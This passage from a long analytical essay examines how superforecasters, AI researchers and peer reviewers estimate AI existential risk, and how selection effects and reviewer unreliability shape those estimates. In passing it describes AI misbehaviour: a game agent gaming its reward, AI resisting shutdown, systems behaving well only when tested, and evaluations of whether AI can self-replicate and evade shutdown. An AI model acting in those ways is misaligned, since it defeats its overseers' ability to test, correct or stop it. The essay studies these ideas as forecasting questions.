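Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Philosophers now have this kind of debate in their own journals. In *AI Survival Stories* (December 2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to philosophers who had criticised their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI.

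### The superforecasters' answers

In 2023, 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, reviewed Carlsmith's report. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, organised the reviews with money from Open Philanthropy. The forecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and revised their forecasts. Carlsmith compared their final medians with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

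| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses all its power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but that people would cope with them much better. Their answers to the first three premises multiply to 42%, about twice his 21%. Their answers to the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. A sceptic who cited only their 1% would hide that they found the first three premises more convincing than Carlsmith did.

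The last row also shows why a funder should ask for the overall probability as well as its parts. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall probability they gave directly. When asked a broader question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The questions cover different periods and make different assumptions, so the answers don't contradict each other, but a donor would react very differently to 0.2% and 6%.

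Forecasting skill is less obviously relevant to premise 6, that it would be an existential catastrophe if machines permanently took all power from people, because this is partly a question about what is valuable. Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. The three philosophers who gave a number, Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad, put the premise at 90%, 80% and 98% respectively. Thorstad gave it a higher probability than Carlsmith did, even though Thorstad's overall estimate was the lowest of all.

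Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat, because the written reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far a good short-term record applied to questions about 2070, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that lower numbers from the superforecasters had to reduce his confidence if higher ones would have raised it. He had not written down beforehand what he expected them to say, so it was harder to tell how much their answers should have surprised him.

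### Economists, markets and a contest

Economists are obvious people to ask about the part of the argument that concerns very capable AI's effect on the economy. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, examined whether such AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. The basic mechanism is that if machines can do all the work people do, the economy can use its output to build more machines, which produce more output, without waiting for more workers to be born.

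An economist could accept the model behind this forecast but doubt its input, that machines will be able to do all the work. An economist could also object to the model itself. If machines could do nine tenths of all work and every product needed each kind of work in fixed proportions, people could all move to the remaining tenth, but total output could then rise at most tenfold, however many machines there were. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach that limit in about nine years. AI developers may know more than economists about what machines will be able to do, but economists are better placed to estimate how much the last tenth would slow everything else.

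Carlsmith noted in 2023 that academic economists generally gave explosive growth from AI a lower probability than he did, and that market prices also implied a lower one. He treated this as some evidence against his own view. But an economist's low estimate could come from doubts about the model or from doubts about AI, and a donor should give much less weight to doubts about AI.

The same problem came up in 2023, when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for new considerations that might change its views on AI. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. In one winning essay, Halperin and colleagues used interest rates to infer what investors expected. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates must be higher to persuade them to. In a textbook model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly people's impatience plus a multiple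 of the growth they expect. With an impatience of 1% and a multiple of 1, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, while expected growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. Actual rates were far below 31%, so either markets were badly wrong or transformative AI was not close.

One reader objected to the model, arguing that news of transformative AI might make people save *more*, because they hoped to live longer or feared missing out on enormous profits, and that this would push interest rates down. Others accepted that markets did not expect transformative AI but said that most investors had never seriously considered it. If they were right, interest rates accurately reflected an uninformed opinion, as did the silence of experts who had never read MIRI's arguments.

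A contest is a cheap way to invite dissent, and it can reach critics whom a funder would not have thought to hire. But it attracts people who already have something to say, and the judges here worked for Open Philanthropy, whose views the entrants were challenging. Before the contest, the judges' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%. Afterwards, an organiser said that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views very much. Open Philanthropy did not say which arguments had influenced anyone, and several readers complained that they could not tell what to learn from the results.

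### The missing first answer

None of these exercises shows clearly whether study brings people's views closer together, because the published records don't include what participants thought before they began. Carlsmith's first reviewers gave their probabilities only after reading his report, so Garfinkel, for example, may have moved a long way towards Carlsmith's view or hardly at all. The superforecasters gave answers before and after their discussion, but they too had already read the report.

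A funder could fix this by asking every reviewer for a probability before they read anything, after they read the argument, and after the author replies. Reviewers should also write down what would change their minds. Even that might not produce agreement. Schwarz and MIRI's supporters understood each other's position on blackmail fairly well and still disagreed, and no experiment will settle whether you should pay a blackmailer. In the disagreement about alignment, by contrast, experiments on new AI systems can test at least some of what Garfinkel and Carlsmith expected from training.

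## What AI researchers and forecasters say when asked

Insiders often explain outsiders' doubts by saying that nobody has properly explained the arguments to them. If they are right, people who know the arguments should be more worried than people who don't, and people who hear them for the first time should become more worried. A single survey can check the first prediction, but checking the second requires surveying people before and after they hear the arguments, which few researchers have done.

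### Emails to experts

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the community blog LessWrong, emailed academics and AI researchers to ask what they thought about AI risk, and published their answers. His later questions, collected in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), included when AI would match people at science and programming, and how fast it might then improve itself. He also asked how likely human extinction was within 100 years if someone built a self-modifying AI that was "not provably non-dangerous". His interviewees included the statistician Larry Wasserman, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

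A 2012 interview with Abram Demski, then a doctoral student who later worked at MIRI, shows how fragile an expert's estimate can be. He thought extinction was quite likely if a human-level AI set its own long-term goals (probability 0.1), grew up without being socialised (0.1), found spare computing power on the internet (0.9), wanted something very bad for people (0.5) and had no equally capable rivals (0.1). These probabilities multiply to 0.00045, which he rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other scenarios. His first version included an extra factor of 0.1, so the published risk was ten times lower until a commenter noticed. Demski also wondered whether he had just kept listing reasons to make the number smaller, which is close to the mistake Nate Soares later saw in Carlsmith's six premises.

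Kruel chose whom to write to, so the series can't show how common any opinion was. His questions also used the field's vocabulary. Demski objected that "provably non-dangerous" might be the wrong way to think about the problem, and an academic who had never seen the phrase had to guess what it meant.

### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers. Almost all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. The invitation email did not mention AI safety. According to Gates, very few people replied, which biased the sample towards friendly people.

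Gates (2022) described the method in a talk at Stanford. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with the benefits and risks of AI in general. Gates then asked when AI would be capable enough to run a company, and put two arguments to the researcher. The first was that very intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. In the talk, Gates illustrated this with a program trained to play a boat-racing game. Its trainers rewarded it for points, so it ignored the race and circled one corner of the course, collecting bonuses. The second argument was that very intelligent systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off.

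About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who had were only slightly more likely to accept the first argument. Of the 95 researchers who responded to it, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of alignment.

Some researchers objected that ordinary progress would solve the problem, or that developers would test a system before releasing it. Others pointed out that people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. Researchers answered the second argument by saying that nobody would design an AI with such incentives, or that people could physically stop it. About a fifth of the 97 thought that AI as capable as a person would never exist, mostly because they couldn't see how progress at the time would lead to it.

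More reading might change some of these views. Anyone who relies on testing should at least hear the reply that a capable system could behave well only during the test. But "nobody would build it like that" is a forecast about engineering, and a working engineer may be better at making it than the person arguing that AI is dangerous. Gates also sympathised with researchers who thought it too early to predict how future systems would fail. Someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s would have known nothing about deep learning and could hardly have made progress.

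In a follow-up five to six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the best evidence in the early interviews that hearing the arguments matters. But a "lasting effect" could be large or small, and could in principle be in either direction. Gates also believed the case and argued for it during the interviews, and nobody spent an hour presenting the other side. Of the 58 people asked directly whether they had changed their minds about anything, 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unmoved.

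### Thousands of short answers

AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI risk field, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues and offered them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Katja Grace ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but the AI Impacts blog still listed no results from it in May 2026, so the 2023 figures are the newest available.

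Everyone received a question about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Everyone also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

| What the question asked about | Number who answered | Median probability | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if such AI is built | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
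| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control the AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from any AI advance, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. The mean for the first question was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the second question, gives its mean as 16.2%. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the typical researcher's estimate of the same event as 5% or 16%.

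The median in the third row should not be higher than the one in the second. Losing control of an AI is only one way AI could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median was higher among people who read the more specific question, probably because it helped them picture how this could happen.

Wording had even larger effects on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but gave 2116 when asked about every job, even though a job is a collection of tasks. When they were asked for the year in which the chance of success at every task would reach 50%, their answer was 17 years away, compared with 34 when they were given years and asked for the probability.

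In another study, which Grace (2025) mentions in *FAQ*, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean a tiny probability, because someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. This argument is reasonable, but it rules out only one kind of error. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives little support for any particular probability.

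The survey contains a useful test of whether ignorance keeps estimates low. It asked how much people had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had talked about it a few times at most, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Grace uses this to show that worried volunteers did not inflate the results. It also means that a typical AI researcher who had barely considered the question already saw a 5% chance of such an outcome, whether for the reasons AI risk researchers give or for others.

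Some respondents also read Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, which is that with a very capable AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Afterwards, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

More than half of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Insiders, by contrast, think that researchers don't know the arguments.

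Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI did not rise in the year ChatGPT appeared, as they should have if greater familiarity with powerful AI made researchers more worried. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved 13 years closer, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, where it had been in 2016. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority did rise, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

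### Asking what worries people most

A larger survey appears to give very different results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 researchers, collected in mid-2024. Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named an existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs all came up much more often. About 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

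O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think the question treats researchers as having special access to the future, hides how uncertain they are, and lets the survey's organisers decide what counts as a risk. An open question avoids that. The 3% does not contradict the 5%, because the two surveys measured different things. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of false information is certain may sensibly name misinformation as their greatest worry. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 3% as evidence that 97% of AI researchers see no existential risk, or the 5% as evidence that AI researchers are mainly afraid of extinction.

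Critics can question both surveys' samples because most people invited to each did not respond, and their views are unknown. Grace gives a response rate of 15% for the 2023 survey and 4% for the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, but the 15% includes people who only started the survey, while the 4% does not. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3%) gave answers that were included in the analysis. The fairer comparison is therefore 15% with 7.6%.

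Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of those asked said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and the respondents differed between the two surveys, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

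### Knowing the vocabulary

Severin Field tested the ignorance explanation more directly in a survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, by asking which concepts from AI risk research they knew as well as what they believed. Most (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the idea behind Gates's second argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field saw two broad outlooks among the experts, that AI is a tool people can control and that it is an agent they may not be able to control.

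It is tempting to conclude that teaching the concepts would make the doubters worry. But the same correlation would appear if the arguments had no effect on anybody. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 40 are inclined to worry about AI and 60 are not. Half of the worriers look up the field's ideas, while only a tenth of the others bother, and nobody changes their mind:

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
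|---|---|---|---|
| Know the concepts | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| Don't know them | 20 | 54 | 27% |

In a survey of these people, those who know the concepts would be almost three times as likely to be worried, even though no one became worried by learning them. The same selection effect makes agreement inside the field weak evidence. Knowing a term is also a poor test of knowing the argument. A researcher in Gates's sample, for example, could accept that an AI might resist being switched off without knowing the idea has a name.

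This selection can affect even who attends a public event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at one such event, at Harvard, before it began. Their average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording of the question differed slightly and AI had improved a great deal in between, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend. Someone who surveyed the audience only afterwards might have attributed their worry to the speakers.

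Leading researchers who know the subject well also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, or may have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress, and neither explanation has much to do with who has heard the arguments.

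### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or general existential risk. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and then again after reading what other teams had written. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

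These were the medians for the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Experts on nuclear war and pandemics | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% |

The superforecasters had heard the case by the end, but months of discussion barely brought the groups closer together. They disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Open Philanthropy, which had not funded the tournament, later awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for the results, calling them "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

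How strongly these forecasts challenge the field's view depends on who the experts were. The institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the "domain experts" were insiders, or close to it, so their higher numbers did not independently confirm the field's view. There were also few AI experts. The 95% confidence interval around their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so a different group could easily have given a much lower or higher figure.

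The superforecasters had no such ties, but as with Carlsmith's report, their record may not carry over to such distant questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), there is evidence that they stay accurate for several years in geopolitical forecasting, which mostly concerns events a few months or years away.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group were domain experts, and the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters. The two groups worked together for about two months to find out why they disagreed, with time to question each other in detail.

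The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. This reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 170. The institute had picked people from opposite ends of the argument, so they were probably harder to persuade than a professor with no firm opinion. Even so, the result suggests that funders can't settle the disagreement just by bringing the two sides together.

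The most useful result was that the two sides mostly agreed AI could eventually go very badly wrong, but the sceptics thought it would take much longer and that people would have time to notice and respond. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. A donor who heard only the sceptics' figure of 0.12% would have thought they found the idea absurd.

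The institute also looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best it found was whether an independent group such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Most of the disagreement therefore came from general assumptions about how quickly the world changes, which no single result would overturn.

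### Who has forecast AI better so far

Both groups in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts about AI that have since come due. In 2025 the institute compared them with what had happened. AI systems had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had beaten most expectations on three standard tests, which cover competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY). The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to these results. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters', which gives a likelihood ratio in the experts' favour:

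| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the experts were closer on all four questions. These results are far from independent, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all four. The combined ratio may therefore be closer to 4 than to the roughly 65 that independent results would give. That still favours the experts on how fast AI improves. They had no such advantage on the tournament's other short-term questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due.

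Forecasters may have caught up since then. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews the results of an open contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. Taken together, the entrants' forecasts were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

The sceptics' reasons determine how far this should move a donor towards the experts' view of extinction. If a superforecaster estimated 0.38% because they expected AI to arrive slowly, the last few years should have raised that estimate a good deal. But the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report expected powerful AI and were optimistic because they thought people would cope with it, and an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics doesn't show whether people can control a much more capable one.

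### What happens to people who change their minds

A more basic problem with asking outsiders is that the ones who are persuaded stop counting as outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the work that made deep learning possible, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for it with Yann LeCun. For most of their careers neither was known for worrying about AI catastrophe, but in 2023 both said publicly that they had come to take it seriously. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%.

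In 2020 a donor looking for eminent outside experts could have chosen any of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. By 2024 many people would have counted Hinton and Bengio as members of the AI risk camp, leaving only LeCun, who has long dismissed AI risk, as an outsider. A poll of the remaining outsiders would then have found that none shared the field's concern, even though two of the original three had come to share it.

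The field benefits from a different kind of double counting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 20% estimate and introduces him as a Turing Award winner and the most cited living scientist. Citing his credentials is fair, because his change of mind is evidence from someone well placed to judge. But it should count once, as the verdict of a persuaded outsider. Each later statement he signs with other insiders adds much less evidence.

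An invented example shows how badly this can mislead a poll. Suppose there are 100 outside professors. Half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and half at 10%, so they average 5.5%. There are also 20 insiders, who all say 50%. The professors then read the arguments. Of those who began at 10%, 25 move to 30% and start to speak in public about the danger, so the next pollster lists them as insiders. Nobody else changes their mind:

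| | Before reading | After, in their original groups | After, in their new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' average | 5.5% | 10.5% | 4% |
| Insiders' average | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Everyone's average | 12.9% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

Nobody became less worried, and 25 people became much more worried. Yet by the last column both groups' averages have fallen, because the people who switched were the most worried outsiders and became the least worried insiders. A journalist could write that experts on both sides were calming down. The better the arguments had worked, the more the remaining outsiders would be people whom nothing could persuade.

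People who study the case for years, stop believing it and take ordinary jobs in machine learning are also missing from the insiders' average. Those left in the field will then seem more unanimous than the full group of people who have studied the question closely. A count that puts Hinton back among the outsiders should also put the people who left back among the insiders.

AI Impacts mostly avoids the problem in its surveys by choosing people based on where they have published, not what they believe. A professor who becomes alarmed and keeps publishing at NeurIPS would still be invited. But each wave surveys a new sample, so readers can't tell which individuals changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which began in June 2025, asks the same members new questions every few weeks or months. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys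 and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

A funder commissioning outside reviews can do something similar on a small scale. It should write down who counts as an outsider before anyone reads the argument, and keep each person in that group whatever they later conclude. If 3 of 10 reviewers come to share the field's concern and join the field, the funder should still report that 3 of 10 outsiders were persuaded.

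## How well expert review works in general

Research on ordinary peer review suggests that a funder who finds that an argument persuaded 3 of 10 outside reviewers might get a different result from another ten. The reviewers in these studies are specialists judging work in or near their own subject, so ignorance of AI risk can't explain their disagreements. Anyone who rejects outside review because the reviewers disagree would also have to reject most review by insiders.

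### One pile of papers, two committees

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice tested their reviewing by giving a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second test, held in 2021, and found that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had run the process again. The committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

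The two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, only about a third less than if they had chosen at random. Both rejected most of what they read, so they would often have agreed by luck. The 2021 figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Out of 100 papers, both accepted about 11 or 12, both rejected about 65, and they split on 23. Two committees that each picked 23 papers at random would split on about 35.

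The two committees' verdicts still carried some information. Each committee accepted about half of the papers the other accepted, but only about 15% of the papers the other rejected.

If a funder had two advisers who behaved like these committees, the advisers would disagree twice as often as they both approved. Two individual reviewers would probably disagree even more often, because a committee's decision combines several people's opinions. By this standard, the conflicting estimates of difficulty that MIRI's online-learning paper received in 2016 were not unusual.

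Cortes and Lawrence used a simulation to look for the cause of the inconsistency and concluded that it came from reviewers' subjective assessments. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much, because careful reviewers also differ in what they value.

### How many reviewers make a stable average

Grant reviewers may do even worse. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, studied how 43 reviewers rated the same group of 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent,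 but reviewers who found the same number of weaknesses gave very different scores.

But all of these applications had eventually won funding, some at once and some after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show why that matters in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*. They took 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers, and measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between the applications. For a single reviewer, it was about 0.37 across all 72. When they looked only at the best applications, it fell sharply, in several cases to exactly zero. Similarly, a bathroom scale that is often wrong by five kilograms can tell a child from an adult but can't rank boxers in the same weight class.

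Averaging several reviewers' scores helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has reliability

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, mostly of medium to high quality. Each proposal received about 26 reviews. For the overall score, three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer. It took 12 reviewers to reach 0.5, which Forscher and colleagues considered a reasonable minimum for awarding grants.

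The table applies the formula to their figure for similar proposals and to the 0.37 that Erosheva and colleagues found across a wide range of quality. It also shows how often two separate panels would agree on which of two proposals is better, if scores follow a bell curve. By chance alone, they would agree 50% of the time.

| Reviewers on each panel | Reliability, similar proposals | Panels agree | Reliability, wide range | Panels agree |
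|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 52% | 0.37 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 55% | 0.54 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56% | 0.64 | 72% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.88 | 84% |

The number of reviewers a funder needs therefore depends on how much the candidates vary in quality. For a reliability of 0.5, a funder needs two reviewers if the candidates range from poor to excellent, but 12 if all of them are respectable. For a reliability of 0.8, it needs 7 in the first case and 48 in the second. Few funders could find 48 qualified people to read one paper on agent foundations. With two reviewers per paper, Open Philanthropy could hope to learn whether MIRI's work was much worse than normal computer science, but not whether it was slightly better or worse than another decent research programme.

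Forscher and colleagues also analyzed each part of the NIH's form separately. It took 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on "significance", the criterion closest to relevance. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count earlier grants and publications. Karnofsky's request in 2011 for patents and publications would probably have produced similar agreement, but people can agree on a count that is weak evidence of whether the research is useful.

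Agreement among reviewers is higher at some other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities for average ratings of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes agreement among reviewers of a large European Union programme as very high. Some of this variation comes from differences in procedure and in the statistics used, so no single figure can be applied directly to AI risk research.

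Choosing reviewers carefully may not let a funder avoid the cost of a large panel. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, among other factors, predicted agreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the effects were small.

A stable average can also be wrong, since twelve reviewers with the same blind spot will make the same mistake. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, points out that some disagreement is useful because reviewers bring different knowledge. If a philosopher rejects an argument's definition of agency and an engineer accepts its forecast of computing costs, averaging their scores would hide these separate judgments, which are the most useful part of their reviews.

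### What discussion does to a panel

Real panels usually meet before they decide. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, describe four panels that their team set up to imitate the NIH's. The four panels reviewed overlapping sets of applications, and the team measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

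Reviewers on a panel who started far apart, exchanged reasons and ended up close together would naturally feel that the discussion had worked. They could learn that another panel had reached a different conclusion only by comparing results, which panels rarely do. The AI risk research community is in a similar position, because its members talk to one another constantly. Their agreement may be well founded, but a separate group of equally able people might have agreed on something else.

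Reviewers also react unevenly to one another's scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators could revise their scores for research projects after seeing others' scores. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. A funder who lets reviewers compare scores before the final vote may therefore get harsher and less independent scores. It is safer to record every score before reviewers confer, then use the discussion to find misunderstandings.

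### Specialists are harsher, and everyone marks down novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reviewers judge proposals differently when the topic is far from their own work. It used a real competition for research ideas about diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system. The 142 reviewers were researchers from one medical school. About a third had published on these diseases, a third had only co-authored with someone who had, and a third had neither connection. Each scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10. Boudreau and colleagues assigned the proposals at random and hid the applicants' names, so they could tell whether distance itself affected the scores.

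In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators from outside a proposal's disease area scored it 0.37 points higher on average than those inside it. The researchers also measured distance more finely, by comparing the subject keywords on each proposal with those on the evaluator's own papers. Going from the closest evaluator to the most distant added about another point, where the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws, while a proposal's merits are easier for anyone to see.

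If the medical result carries over to AI risk research, outsiders' distance from the field should make them too kind, although insiders often expect them to be unfairly harsh. The lukewarm reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016 would then be more generous than a close specialist's, and an outsider's praise would be weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

Distance also changed which proposals ranked highest. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of the average of everyone's, a proposal moved 31.8 places on average. In two random rankings of 150 proposals, a proposal's place would differ by about 50 on average. The closest experts seemed to draw finer distinctions between strong proposals. Boudreau and colleagues doubt that averaging many distant reviewers can make up for what each of them misses.

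Distance between evaluator and proposal raised scores, but novelty lowered them overall. The experiment measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. On a linear estimate, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points below the least novel one, but the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and a little novelty raised scores. Close and distant evaluators marked down novel proposals similarly. They may have been right to do so, since the experiment could not rule out that very unusual proposals are worse on average.

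MIRI deliberately picked questions that did not suit established methods, so it should expect almost any panel to score its work lower for that reason. Replacing outsiders with specialists in a related subject would not remove this penalty. A funder willing to take risks on unusual work could ask reviewers to estimate the best plausible outcome separately from their overall score.

The evaluators were all medical researchers, whose fields are much closer to each other than logic is to forecasting future AI, so these results may not apply to outsiders judging AI risk research. Reviewers also differ in how strict they are. The funder can correct for this if each outsider scores several papers, including ordinary ones from their own discipline. A 5 from someone who usually gives 4 is more favourable than a 6 from someone who usually gives 7.

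### Better informed and more biased

Reviewers in the medical school experiment didn't know whose proposals they were reading. On NIH committees, where reviewers do know, close reviewers have the opposite effect. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, collected almost 100,000 NIH grant applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

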